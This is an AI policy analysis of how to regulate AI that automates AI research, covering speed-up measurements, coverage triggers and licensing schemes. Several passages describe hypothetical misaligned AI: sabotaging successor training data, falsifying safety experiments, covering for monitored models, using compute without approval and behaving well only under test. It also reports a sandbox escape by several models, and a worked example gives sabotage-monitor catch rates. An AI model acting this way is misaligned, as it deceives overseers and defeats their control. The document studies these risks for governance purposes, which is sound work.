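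The assessment also exposed a problem with a threshold the company had set itself. Anthropic had planned stronger security and monitoring once AI fit two years' progress into one. In August it reported a speed-up of less than a factor of 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from the company's private numbers. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. In November Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

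### How quickly the lengths of tasks are growing

METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is the length of task that a model completes half the time, judged by how long a skilled person would need. METR has measured it for models from many companies, and the longest was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

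IFP's August report used an older doubling time of roughly seven months. At that rate the horizon grows about threefold in a year, compared with tenfold at the newer rate. IFP also saw limited evidence that partial automation was speeding up AI in general, noted that Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent acceleration, and called the risks "understudied". The METR assessment has since strengthened the evidence for acceleration, but only at one company and on one kind of task.

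### What faster progress could do

IFP describes three dangers, which are separate enough that a rule against one may do nothing about the others.

Faster AI progress may leave society too little time to prepare. Suppose a laboratory finds that its new model can break into the software that hospitals use, and the hospitals need nine months to replace that software. At the current pace of progress, criminals would have an equally capable model in a year, three months after the hospitals finish. If progress doubles in speed, criminals would have one in six months, and the hospitals would be three months late.

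Clymer, Duan and colleagues call this adaptation lag. In *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025), they pointed out that government institutes at the time tested models only before public release and had no way to monitor those in use inside a company. The hospital example assumes that AI doesn't speed up defence too. If it also halves the time needed to replace the software, the hospitals keep their margin. IFP worries most about fields where attackers have the advantage, such as engineered viruses, since AI might help design a virus much sooner than anyone could develop and distribute a countermeasure.

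Another danger is that people lose track of how their own AI systems are made. Competition pushes companies to hand most research to agents, and reviewers already struggle with the volume of code. Clymer and colleagues describe how a model with aims of its own could, in that position, plant hidden goals in the data that trains its successor, falsify a safety experiment, or fail to report bad behaviour when a developer uses it to monitor other models. It could also use the company's chips for unapproved research.

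These scenarios are hypothetical and depend on a model having such aims and hiding them. The closest real case is the July 2026 break-in at OpenAI, in which several copies of unreleased models worked together to escape from a sandbox, a closed environment for testing software. The break-in is strong evidence that agents can act outside their limits in a laboratory, but it does not show a model corrupting its successor. Anthropic itself warns that full recursive self-improvement (RSI) might increase the risk of humans losing control over AI systems.

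Faster progress could also give one company too much power. If a laboratory uses its best model for two months before selling it, doubling the pace of progress would make that lead equal to four months at the earlier pace. IFP suggests that a large enough lead could give a company economic dominance, or an advantage in hacking or persuasion, but calls these risks speculative.

Measures against one danger can make another worse. Clymer and colleagues want laboratories to guard their software against theft by the best-resourced attackers, because a stolen model may spread dangerous abilities. They also acknowledge that wider access can strengthen defences and reduce the concentration of power. A rule that restricted the best models to two or three companies would reduce theft but increase those companies' power.

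### Harm that nobody can undo

Liability works best when the party at fault can repair the damage or pay for it. If a faulty heater burns down a house, the maker compensates the owner, which gives other makers a reason to be careful. Clymer and colleagues consider much larger harms, including the disruption of key government institutions and tens of millions of deaths. No company could pay for that. Since a company can't lose more than it owns, the threat of damages gives it too little reason to avoid harms this large.

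Theft is also hard to reverse, because a company can switch off its own service but can't recall a model's weights once someone has copied them. Clymer and colleagues describe scenarios in which a stolen or escaped model might keep improving and become extremely dangerous only months or years later.

Errors could also pass from one model to the next. Suppose an agent hides a flaw in the training data for its successor, which then writes training data for a third model. The developer might not notice the flaw, and if it found the flaw only in the third model, it might have to discard all three, along with any code they had written. This harm is reversible in principle, but it becomes harder to undo with each generation, which is an argument for checking early in the chain.

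One weakness of the argument from irreversibility is that it does not include a probability. People could make the same argument against almost any new technology, since nobody can rule out a permanent disaster. Delay can also do permanent harm, because people may die waiting for a cure that AI would have found sooner, and economists have tried to weigh these risks against each other. The argument is strongest when the harm would be severe, its chance is more than remote and the precaution would sacrifice little.

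IFP sets similar conditions. It says near-term measures should target only activities that could cause serious and irreversible harm, should not disadvantage more cautious companies or countries, and should have few downsides, or bring other benefits, if the risk never materialises. It also wants to avoid creating a regulator whose powers officials are likely to misuse, since agencies can be hard to abolish. IFP would support slowing down only if measurements crossed an agreed threshold.

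A more practical reason to start early is that some preparation takes a long time. Clymer and colleagues estimated in 2025 that most of the safety practices they recommend need over two years to put in place. If time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would grow about a hundredfold in two years. A company that waited for clear signs of danger before securing its data centres would probably finish too late.

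### Friction in self-improvement

The case for urgency weakens if the cycle of AI improving AI slows down by itself. In *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert (2026) accepts that AI has become central to AI research but still expects progress to look more like a straight line than an exponential curve. He thinks friction breaks three assumptions behind recursive self-improvement: that models keep producing better models, that each generation brings a bigger improvement than the last, and that the process loses no efficiency.

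Much of the friction arises because agents can optimise only narrow goals. An agent can lower a single error score by trying one change after another, as AutoML does, but the best researchers make many ideas work together and balance many measures at once. People may also not find a model with a better score more useful. Lambert also expects agents to repeat each other's work as companies add more of them, so that each extra chip adds less progress, which corresponds to a low λ in the feedback model. He adds Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's idea of a "complexity brake", in which each advance in understanding intelligence makes the next one harder, which corresponds to a high β.

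Lambert wrote in March 2026, before METR's assessment, and a doubled pace is faster than his account suggests. But METR measured progress on tasks with clear answers, where he thought agents would do well, so the finding does not refute him.

Newer evidence on open-ended work supports his distinction. In November tests, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The training method behind recent gains in coding and mathematics needs results that a computer can check, but it may take months to find out whether a choice of research direction was right.

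Everyday work also looks harder than the tests. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues from internal OpenAI and Google data that agents manage far shorter tasks in practice than popular forecasts imply, and that the gap is growing. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks, which implies a time horizon of at most a few hours on real work, whereas METR's figure for public models was up to 27 hours. Naam points out that test designers favour tasks a program can mark, while real jobs come with vague instructions and old code.

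People who want early limits can accept all this and still worry. OpenAI's success rate on those tasks is low, but it doubled in seven months. Agents may also not need good judgement to speed up research, because people can supply it. One Anthropic researcher told METR that staff find promising directions by giving Claude ten ideas at once and seeing which work. The friction Lambert describes would make full recursive self-improvement less likely, but it would not prevent two or three years of unusually fast progress, which might be enough for defences to fall behind.

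### Whether officials can write good rules yet

Dean Ball, an AI policy writer, takes rapid acceleration seriously but opposes binding standards for now. In *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, published in Hyperdimensional in February 2026, even his pessimistic forecast is that automated research will produce noticeably better models every one to two months, instead of every three to four. He also considers an intelligence explosion possible. But he doubts that officials could design safety, security or testing standards that would improve on what the laboratories do, and thinks an attempt would probably make things worse.

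Beyond the usual complaint about slow bureaucracies, he argues that advanced AI will change which safeguards are possible, because better tools will exist, and which are desirable, because people will understand the risks better. A rule written in 2026 could therefore lock in the wrong technique. The difficulty of defining recursive self-improvement in a statute supports his argument. So does aviation, where regulators could write precise rules for code generators partly because those tools follow fixed rules.

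One reply is that waiting does not guarantee better rules. IFP expects that if serious harm appears, the public will demand action at once, and legislators may pass something crude. Its example is the proposed ban on AI data centres, which would slow research but also take away computing that could help solve other problems. A legislature that had already prepared thresholds and trained inspectors would have better choices.

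Another reply is that the evidence Ball would wait for may never become public on its own. Anthropic decided what METR could publish about its speed-up, and OpenAI chooses which of its figures to release. A law could give a regulator confidential access to the redacted pages without publishing McCandlish's roadmap. This kind of law would apply before any harm, but would not require officials to know the right way to train a model. IFP's first recommendations and the reporting duty OpenAI favours both take this approach.

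Ball's own proposal is similar. He accepts that the laboratories should not be trusted blindly, and compares them to a company that must publish its accounts but has no auditor. He would have private expert bodies, under federal oversight, verify that each laboratory keeps its own safety promises. Officials would not have to write the standards, but the laboratories would still write their own. An auditor could confirm that Anthropic had measured its speed-up as promised, but would have no power to object if the company had set the threshold at three years of progress per year instead of two.

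## Deciding which systems and activities are covered

Even Ball's scheme of private auditors needs a test for whether the rules apply to a company. Legislators and AI companies have proposed four kinds. A rule can apply to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing, to developers above a certain size, to models with a certain measured ability, or to anyone who carries out a certain activity, such as using AI to build AI. The choice matters because a hospital that tunes a small prediction model and a laboratory whose agents tune the next frontier model are both literally using software to improve AI.

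### Training computation

The best-known compute threshold is in the European Union's AI Act of 2024. The Act's strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", broadly meaning models that match the most advanced ones and could cause large-scale harm. Regulators presume that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The total includes the first long training run, the production of artificial training data and later fine-tuning.

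A developer with 10,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, would reach 10^25 operations in 29 days. Because the developer has to reserve the chips in advance, it knows before it starts whether it will cross the threshold. No other trigger gives such reliable advance notice. The Act therefore requires a company to notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or of learning that it will.

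A developer can contest the presumption by arguing that its model poses no systemic risk despite the computing used to train it, and the Commission can designate a smaller model on other grounds, such as its test results or number of users. The Commission can also move the threshold, and it will probably need to, because the same amount of computing produces more capable models each year. If methods double in efficiency every nine months, as Cunningham and colleagues found for models that match GPT-2, a developer in December 2026 could match a model trained with 10^25 operations in August 2024 using about 1.2 × 10^24. The rate for larger models may differ. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on dangerous abilities, says that advances in reasoning can bring new abilities with less training than before, which is another reason the threshold may need to move.

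Internal use is also a weak point. According to the Act's preamble, the duties do not apply to a model that a company uses purely for internal processes, provided these are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A laboratory might argue that research on its next model qualifies. A regulator could reply that such research is essential to a company that sells models. The wording allows both readings.

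The Act's Code of Practice, a voluntary text from July 2025, helps companies show that they comply. Its safety chapter names four systemic risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The Code lists automated AI R&D and self-improvement as abilities that companies should consider when they look for risks, not as separate systemic risks, though its description of loss of control mentions models that create or improve AI on their own. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has risk tiers for the same four dangers.

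The Code does not set a level of research automation at which extra duties begin. Companies that sign it define their own risk tiers, so the compute threshold determines which models are covered, and the companies' own capability thresholds determine much of what follows. Those thresholds also came before the law. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes company safety policies as a foundation for the EU Act and for state laws in California and New York.

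### The size of the developer

A size test uses figures from a company's accounts. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, imposes its heaviest duties on developers that have used more than 10^26 operations to train a model and had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. It counts the revenue of affiliated companies, so a large firm can't avoid these duties by moving its laboratory into a small subsidiary.

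Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes a federal law with a similar combination. It would apply to models trained with more than 10^25 operations if the developer earned more than $500 million from AI or spent more than $1 billion on AI R&D. The spending test is meant to cover laboratories that sell nothing. A start-up with no product would meet it with an AI research budget of $1.2 billion, but not with one of $900 million.

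The main argument for a size test is the cost of compliance. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress, bases its requirements on the size of the developer. Scott Franklin, one of the sponsors, says in Representative Jay Obernolte's press release *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) that the bill ties coverage to research investment so that smaller companies can spend their time building technology instead of dealing with red tape.

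Revenue is easy to check, and a company would rarely cut its revenue to avoid a safety report, but revenue is a weak indicator of danger. Fifty people with borrowed chips could train a model that finds flaws in hospital software. Revenue tests can also lag behind a company's growth. A company whose revenue grew from $200 million to $2 billion within one year would be exempt from SB 53's heaviest duties for that whole year.

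### Measured capability

The dangers of fast progress, such as too little time to build defences, depend on what AI systems can do. The most direct trigger is therefore a system's abilities, if someone can measure them. The policies of three laboratories contain the most detailed attempts to define such a trigger for automated AI R&D.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, sets a threshold that can be met in two ways. The first is a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and research engineers at a cost within a factor of five. The second requires Anthropic to "observe or expect" AI progress at double both the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automation accounts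 for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to further acceleration.

In the policy's example of doubled progress, a normal year brings three times the computing and methods three times as efficient, for a combined ninefold gain. Twice the rate of progress would fit two such years into one, for a gain of 9 × 9, or 81 times.

In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified its February 2026 wording, which spoke of compressing two years of progress into one, acknowledging that readers could take it to mean a doubling of researchers' productivity. In the feedback model described earlier, with λ at 0.5, doubling the research effort makes software improve only 1.4 times as fast, rather than twice as fast. A statute with similarly loose wording could come into force long before its drafters intended.

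Anthropic once had a lower threshold, for a model that could fully automate entry-level AI research. On 10 February 2026 it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". The rewritten policy took effect two weeks later, and the July version has no entry-level threshold.

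OpenAI's policy has two levels for what it calls AI self-improvement. A model reaches "High" if its effect is "equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches "Critical" if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024 and keeps up that pace for several months. OpenAI calls the superhuman scientist a leading indicator and the speed-up a lagging one. The lag is large. If "several months" means three, the company would have made 15 months of progress at the 2024 rate before the test was met.

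*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a critique from the online AI safety community, objects that OpenAI gives no criterion for a "superhuman" scientist. It also notes that outside bodies tested GPT-5.5 for biological risks, cyber risks and deliberate underperformance, but that the model's safety documentation listed no outside testing for self-improvement.

The April 2026 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* uses "critical capability levels", the minimum capabilities a model needs to open a path to severe harm. In the February 2025 edition, one such level for AI research was a substantial acceleration in progress, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate. Another was a model that could do all the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at roughly comparable cost.

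For most dangers, Google DeepMind assumes that criminals may try harder than its own testers to draw out a model's abilities. For AI research, it does not expect outsiders to put in significantly more effort than it does, so it may use evidence of how much AI speeds up its own research alongside formal tests. This is sensible, but it makes much of the evidence private. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the new version, concludes that the framework still relies on internal judgement with limited outside accountability.

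The policies also differ in what happens at the threshold, so a legislature that copied one would get very different rules depending on which it chose. OpenAI would halt further development at Critical until it had specified adequate safeguards. Google DeepMind would require adequate security for the model's weights before further development, but safeguards against harmful behaviour only before release or "high-risk internal deployment". Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development and have AI search the logs for problems, to run ambitious security projects, and to publish reports that an outside expert reviews. METR estimated an acceleration of about two at Anthropic, which would be close to Anthropic's threshold and far below OpenAI's factor of five.

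Tests of individual tasks are becoming less useful. According to Webull, Anthropic's August risk report said its most concrete task-based evaluations had begun to "saturate", meaning that a better model no longer gets a noticeably better score. Assessors then have to rely on broader evidence. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), Anthropic supplied results from its internal monitoring for signs of acceleration and the questions from a staff survey on model use.

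### A threshold met on expectation

Anthropic's share-offering documents show how such a threshold works in practice. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compared three versions. The 26 October version warned that Anthropic might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November Anthropic added that this had already occurred, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. UA.News reported in *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold* that, at that point, Anthropic had not designated any of its current models as exceeding the threshold.

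On 10 November Anthropic declared the threshold met, based on its forecasts for later models and its general pace of research rather than on results from existing models. A day earlier, it had written in the documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner notes that the two statements are compatible because the earlier one concerns a single model and the later one concerns the direction of the company's research.

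A good reason to count expectations is that a benchmark score arrives after the research that produced the model, so a company that waits for the score makes its safety decision late. The scores may also be inconclusive. METR's confidence interval for the speed-up, 1.5 to 2.8, includes the threshold of 2. METR thought Anthropic might have crossed the threshold by mid-July, but most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. A rule that required the speed-up to be observed could have kept them arguing for months.

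Outsiders can't check a forecast they haven't seen. Zinner points out that the filing does not identify the future models, the amount of acceleration or the date. METR says Anthropic's redactions kept it from describing some evidence, including forecasts for future models. A company can run a voluntary policy this way, but under a statute, a developer whose own forecast triggered its duties would have a reason to forecast low.

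The declaration also required Anthropic to do little that it wasn't already planning. Its policy lists more demanding measures, including security against the best-resourced attackers, but only as recommendations for the whole industry, which the company says it cannot commit to following alone. This made it easier for Anthropic to admit that it had crossed the threshold. If it had adopted OpenAI's rule of halting development, its managers would have had a much stronger incentive to conclude from the uncertain evidence that it had not.

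### The activity itself

A rule could avoid these measurements by regulating the activity of using AI to build AI, but that activity is hard to define. A law covering any "use of an AI system to improve an AI system" would apply to an engineer whose coding assistant completed one line of a training script, and to an online shop that used AutoML to retrain its product recommendations. If the law covered only full recursive self-improvement (RSI), it would not have applied to anything at any laboratory in 2026.

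A workable definition has to specify which AI does the work, which AI it improves, and how much people contribute. The first two are fairly easy. A law could cover only frontier models that work on frontier models, which would exclude businesses such as online shops. But it would still cover every engineer at OpenAI who uses the company's own coding agent, so the law's scope would depend mostly on how it measures people's contribution.

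Chan and colleagues propose measures that could help, including the share of research spending that goes on computing and other capital, how researchers divide their time, how often AI takes part in high-stakes decisions, and lists of what AI systems have permission to do. Permissions look the most promising for a statute, because an inspector could read them in the settings and logs. For example, a law might apply whenever an agent can start a training run on more than 1,000 chips without a named person approving the plan. This would cover a team of agents free to start such runs overnight, but not an engineer who accepts a suggested line of code.

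Companies could comply with such a rule without providing real oversight, by having one person approve 300 plans a day. Chan and colleagues also suggest assessing past oversight, for instance by counting the defects found in AI-produced research. They rate this as one of their most laborious measures, and a regulator would learn of a failure only after it had happened.

Classifying work by its purpose is also difficult. From November 2026 Anthropic has voluntarily barred its new frontier models from improving the capabilities of future ones for 14 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. The rule depends on what counts as improving capabilities. When Claude found the setting that was crashing training jobs, it was doing maintenance, but the repair also let training finish sooner. An experiment on whether a weak model can supervise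 a stronger one is safety research, but it may also produce a better training method. A laboratory under pressure would have good reason to label such work as maintenance or safety.

IFP needs the same distinction for its version of pacing. It would identify the research activities likely to pose severe risks and set a threshold for each. If a company exceeded a threshold, IFP would encourage it to move chips and staff to safety research or to new applications of existing AI. IFP leaves open whether the limits should apply to research above a certain speed or to research on particular kinds of ability. A limit on speed would be easier to define but would require the same measurement of progress that METR and Anthropic found hard to settle.

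### Five cases under each trigger

The differences are easier to see with concrete cases. The figures here are invented but realistic.

- **Hospital:** A hospital group with $3 billion in revenue, none of it from AI, uses AutoML to try 300 designs for a model that predicts which patients will need to return.
- **Start-up:** A company with 30 staff and $20 million in revenue sells a coding assistant that runs on a frontier model rented from a large laboratory. Some customers use it to write AI software.
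- **University:** Researchers test 20,000 small image-recognition networks at 10^16 operations each. The total is 2 × 10^20, one fifty-thousandth of the EU threshold.
- **Laboratory:** A frontier developer with billions in AI revenue leaves a team of agents running overnight to choose training settings for its next model.
- **Open-weight model:** A company with $150 million in revenue and a small research budget trains a coding model with 6 × 10^24 operations and publishes the weights, so that anyone can download and change it.

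The table uses 10^25 operations for computation, Anthropic's proposed figures for size, and the ability to double the pace of AI progress for capability. For the activity, it uses the broadest definition, which is any use of AI to improve AI.

| Case | Computation | Size | Capability | Activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital's AutoML tool | No | No | No | Yes |
| Start-up's coding assistant | Not the start-up, but probably its supplier | No | Not the start-up, but possibly its supplier | Yes, when customers write AI software |
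| University architecture search | No | No | No | Yes |
| Laboratory's overnight agents | The model behind the agents, but not the night's work | Yes | Only if the laboratory finds it has crossed the line | Yes |
| Open-weight coding model | No | No | Possibly, if someone tests it before release | Not the release, but later users who build AI with it |

The broad activity trigger covers far too much. Three of the four cases that clearly fall under it pose none of the dangers that motivate the rule, and the university's search is much like the one Zoph and Le ran in 2016. Restricting the trigger to frontier models that work on frontier models would exclude all three, except where a customer of the start-up is a frontier laboratory.

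The size test gives sensible results for the first four cases, but only because it counts only revenue from AI. Under a test of total revenue, such as SB 53's, the hospital group would exceed $500 million, and only the separate compute condition would exclude it.

A computation threshold covers too little in the most important case. The laboratory's trials are small, so none approaches 10^25 operations. If the company's duties began when its next model crossed the threshold, the agents would already have chosen that model's settings. A capability trigger suits the laboratory better because it depends on what the agents can do, but the laboratory itself holds the evidence of what they can do.

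Combining triggers solves part of this problem. Anthropic's proposal applies only if a model passes the compute test and its developer passes one of the size tests, so it would cover only the laboratory in this group. With only a handful of such companies covered, a legislature could define the activity fairly broadly without affecting hospitals or universities. A rule about agents' permissions would then cover the overnight team whether or not the laboratory had declared that a capability threshold had been met.

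This combination does not cover the open-weight model. Lowering the compute threshold to 5 × 10^24 would not be enough, because the model's developer is also too small to meet either size test. A legislature would have to relax both conditions, which would bring more harmless models under the rule, and as methods improved, another company could soon build an equally good model below the new threshold. The EU's power to designate a model below the threshold suits this case better. But the Commission would have to learn of the model and test it before release, because nobody can recall the weights afterwards, and companies below the threshold have no duty to announce what they are training.

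## Licences for training and release

A threshold such as 10^25 operations determines which developers a rule covers. The strictest requirement the rule can impose is a licence, because the developer may not start until a public authority agrees.

*Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith 2024) divides the development of a frontier model into setting up the chips, training the model and putting it into use. A law can require a licence at any of these stages. In Smith's example, Microsoft would need one for the data centres where OpenAI trains, and OpenAI would need one to train a model there and another to offer it to customers. A simpler law could require a licence only at release, and regulators could refuse it to a company that had trained its model carelessly. Smith points out that this would come too late if thieves copied the weights during training. It would also not cover the weeks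 or months in which a laboratory uses a new model for its own research before releasing it.

### From application to withdrawal

A developer applies before each stage that needs permission. The application should include evidence of how the company protects the weights and training hardware from thieves and disloyal staff, what its tests for dangerous abilities found, and how it will monitor the model once it is in use. An application made before training can contain only plans and results from older or smaller models, because the new model does not exist yet.

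The authority then compares the evidence with a standard. The standard can require steps, such as running certain tests or storing the weights on isolated machines. An examiner can confirm these fairly easily, but a company could complete every step and still release a dangerous model. The standard can instead require a result, such as that the model is very unlikely to help anyone build a biological weapon. This is closer to what the public wants, but Smith wrote in 2024 that the science of evaluating AI was in its infancy, and by 2026 some of the tests were becoming inadequate for new models.

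The authority can attach conditions to a licence, such as regular retesting, prompt reports of accidents or a limit on what the model may do without a person's approval. The licence may expire after a fixed time, so the company has to apply again, or last until the authority withdraws it. Withdrawal can halt a training run or shut down an online service, but it can't recall published weights.

Proposals for such licences date from 2023, when Sam Altman of OpenAI and the researcher Gary Marcus both called for an agency like the FDA, according to Carpenter and Ezell's *An FDA for AI?* (2024). That September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a bipartisan framework that included licences for advanced models. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, followed in 2024 with a model bill that added criminal liability and emergency powers, according to thezvi's *RTFB*. None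 of these proposals became law. President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report certain test results but not to ask permission, and it has since been revoked. Hawley and Blumenthal later proposed a narrower bill, the AI Risk Evaluation Act. It would require developers to disclose their most advanced systems, including the weights, to a federal evaluation programme before deployment, according to *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which supports strict limits on advanced AI.

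### ControlAI's three licences

The campaign group ControlAI has proposed one of the most extensive systems. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* calls for an independent federal agency that would issue three kinds of licence:

- A training licence, for developers who want to train a model with more than 10^25 operations. They would submit plans for managing the risks, including a way to shut the system down.
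- A compute licence, for cloud companies and data centres that can perform more than 10^17 operations per second. They would track their hardware and check who their customers are.
- An application licence, for anyone who builds a product on a licensed model. They would declare its purpose and the sector where people will use it.

The compute licence would apply much more widely than the training licence. About 250 chips of the kind in the earlier example, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, would cross its threshold. A data centre that small would need more than three years to perform 10^25 operations. ControlAI's proposal would therefore regulate many operators that could not realistically train a covered model alone. This makes sense if the concern is that a developer could spread one training run over several sites.

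The application licence would cover a start-up whose coding assistant runs on a rented frontier model. Approval would be automatic for a product very similar to one already licensed, provided it added no significant new capability. ControlAI wants this licence partly to stop companies from building a dangerous general-purpose model and seeking approval for only one narrow use.

The agency would also enforce outright prohibitions, even on models below the thresholds. One is that "AI systems should not improve or develop other AI systems". Read literally, this would outlaw the university's search for image-recognition networks and the hospital's use of AutoML, and no licence could make them legal. Some other bills would ban AI from building AI only until a licensing system exists.

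ControlAI models the agency on the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The president would nominate several commissioners with staggered terms, the Senate would confirm them, and neither party could hold more than half the seats plus one. Fees from the companies would fund the agency, as drug makers' fees help fund the FDA. An expert board could order a dangerous model shut down.

The independence of such a commission is now less secure. For decades, the 1935 Supreme Court precedent *Humphrey's Executor* let Congress protect its commissioners from dismissal by the president, but thezvi noted the precedent's end in mid-2026 in *The Once And Future Fable #5*. Staggered terms and party balance do less to protect a commission's independence if the president can dismiss a commissioner who refuses to approve, or to block, a particular company's model.

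### Anthropic's power to block

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in June 2026 that governments should regulate frontier models as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft, with compulsory testing and the power to block or reverse a release. He had not supported such rules in 2023 and 2024, when nobody knew what form the dangers would take or how to test for them. An early law might have imposed pointless paperwork and missed the real risks. He now considers the risks concrete, mainly because an Anthropic model, Mythos Preview, found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software.

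The *Advanced AI Framework*, the detailed plan that Anthropic (2026) published with the essay, stops short of a licensing system because developers would not apply for permission. Instead, a developer would test its models for four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated R&D that could make any of the other three worse. It would publish the results when it released a model and report on its overall risks at least every six months. An independent evaluator would see the unredacted report, question the company and publish a review.

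A government agency could then act on any of four grounds:

1. The developer has not completed or published the required documents.
2. The evaluator was not independent or qualified enough.
3. The evaluator did not have enough time or access.
4. The developer's assessment or the evaluator's review found that the models, as deployed, pose a significant risk of catastrophe despite their safeguards.

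The agency could seek fines, bar the developer from deploying more covered models until it fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, restrict the use of a model already on the market. To limit this power, Anthropic offers legislators the options of making the agency go to court for each remedy, requiring it to treat equally capable models alike, and forbidding it to act on its own assessment of the risk. The last limit would prevent the agency from acting on a danger that its own staff had found if the developer and the evaluator had both missed it, so the choice of evaluator would matter a great deal. Anthropic acknowledges that companies may pick the most lenient one, and suggests that the government rate evaluators and assign the best at random in high-stakes cases.

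The framework has two gaps in how it covers AI that builds AI. A model that doubled the speed of AI research would not by itself be grounds for action unless someone showed that this made one of the other three risks worse. The framework also doesn't define "deployment", which it uses for both internal use and release, so it is unclear whether a ban on deploying further models would stop a laboratory from using one on its own research. Anthropic would have companies report on internal models that are substantially riskier than those they sell, but a laboratory could use such a model for up to six months before the next report was due. To cover automated R&D, a legislature would have to state that the power to block includes internal use.

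If the authority does nothing, an applicant for a licence must wait, whereas a developer under Anthropic's framework can go ahead. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) analyses a third design, with a compulsory test by the government's AI testing centre, CAISI, before release. The centre could not block a model, and the developer could release it if the centre missed its deadline. The institute concludes that such a rule would have force only if the centre had enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release.

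### An application for a model that writes training code

Suppose the law requires a laboratory to get a licence before it uses a new model internally to write the code that will train the model's successor.

The laboratory states that training the new model took 3 × 10^25 operations on 50,000 chips. At the speed assumed earlier, this would have taken about 17 days. The examiner asks for the data centre's electricity and scheduling records. If the records show that the chips were busy for 30 days, about 2 × 10^25 operations are missing from the application, and the laboratory has to explain them.

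The laboratory also states that the model cannot start a training run on more than 1,000 chips without a named person's approval. The examiner can read the settings, tell the model to start a larger run and see whether the system stops it.

The laboratory's evidence about sabotage is harder to judge. Its engineers hid 200 deliberate flaws in training code, and an automatic monitor caught 188 of them, or 94%. The examiner brings in outside engineers to hide another 200, and the monitor catches only 150, or 75%. The laboratory's flaws were evidently too easy to spot, and even the lower figure covers only tricks that people thought of.

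The laboratory's staff also reviewed 300 code changes that the model made during a trial and found no deliberate flaws. If one change in 100 were flawed, a sample of 300 would contain none only about 5% of the time, so the true rate is probably lower. However, the model will make 10,000 changes a month, and a rate just under 1% would still mean almost 100 flawed ones. To rule out a rate of one in 10,000 with the same confidence, people would have to review about 30,000 changes and recognise every flaw they saw.

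The examiner can't check some important things. The laboratory expects the model to speed up its progress by half, but METR could give only a wide range even for a speed-up that had already happened at Anthropic. Nobody can test the successor, because it doesn't exist yet. The examiner also can't be sure that the model will behave in daily work as it did in the tests. Carpenter and Ezell mention the concern that training may teach advanced models to behave well only during tests.

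A cautious examiner might grant the licence for six months, on condition that the laboratory keeps the 1,000-chip limit, stores the model's logs and reports any attempt to evade the monitor. The laboratory would also have to apply again if it changed the model significantly. This condition would cause the most trouble, because a laboratory may retrain a model or connect it to new tools every week. The examiner could partly solve the problem by approving certain kinds of change in advance, as the FDA does with its change control plans. But those plans need a fixed test that each new version must pass, and the tests available for these models leave the main questions unanswered.

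### Why approval works for medicines

Many supporters of licensing point to the FDA. Carpenter and Ezell, who examined why the FDA's system works, define approval regulation as a regime that requires a company to test its product and uses the results to decide whether the company may proceed. Drug companies test more than they otherwise would because the FDA can refuse approval. They also want to keep the agency's goodwill, since most of their future profit depends on drugs it has yet to approve. That incentive would probably work on AI laboratories too, because they earn most from their newest models.

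Other conditions carry over less well. The table compares medicines with frontier AI as Carpenter and Ezell described it in 2024.

| What approval needs | Medicines | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| A product the regulator can identify | A molecule, which stays the same after approval | A model that further training or new tools can change |
| Known companies | Yes, because trials and patents are expensive and public | Yes for now, but cheaper methods could let in many more |
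| Tests that measure the risk | Known harms, such as liver damage, and statistics from large trials | No established indicators of catastrophic risk |
| Testing the regulator can see | Researchers register trials and run them in hospitals | Companies test in private and keep incomplete records |
| Development that is hard to hide | Doctors, insurers and the police notice unapproved drugs | Large training runs need large data centres, but altering an existing model does not |

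A failed drug is fairly harmless if it is never sold, but thieves can copy and use an AI model even if its developer never releases it. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether developers should need approval before large training runs, and not only before release.

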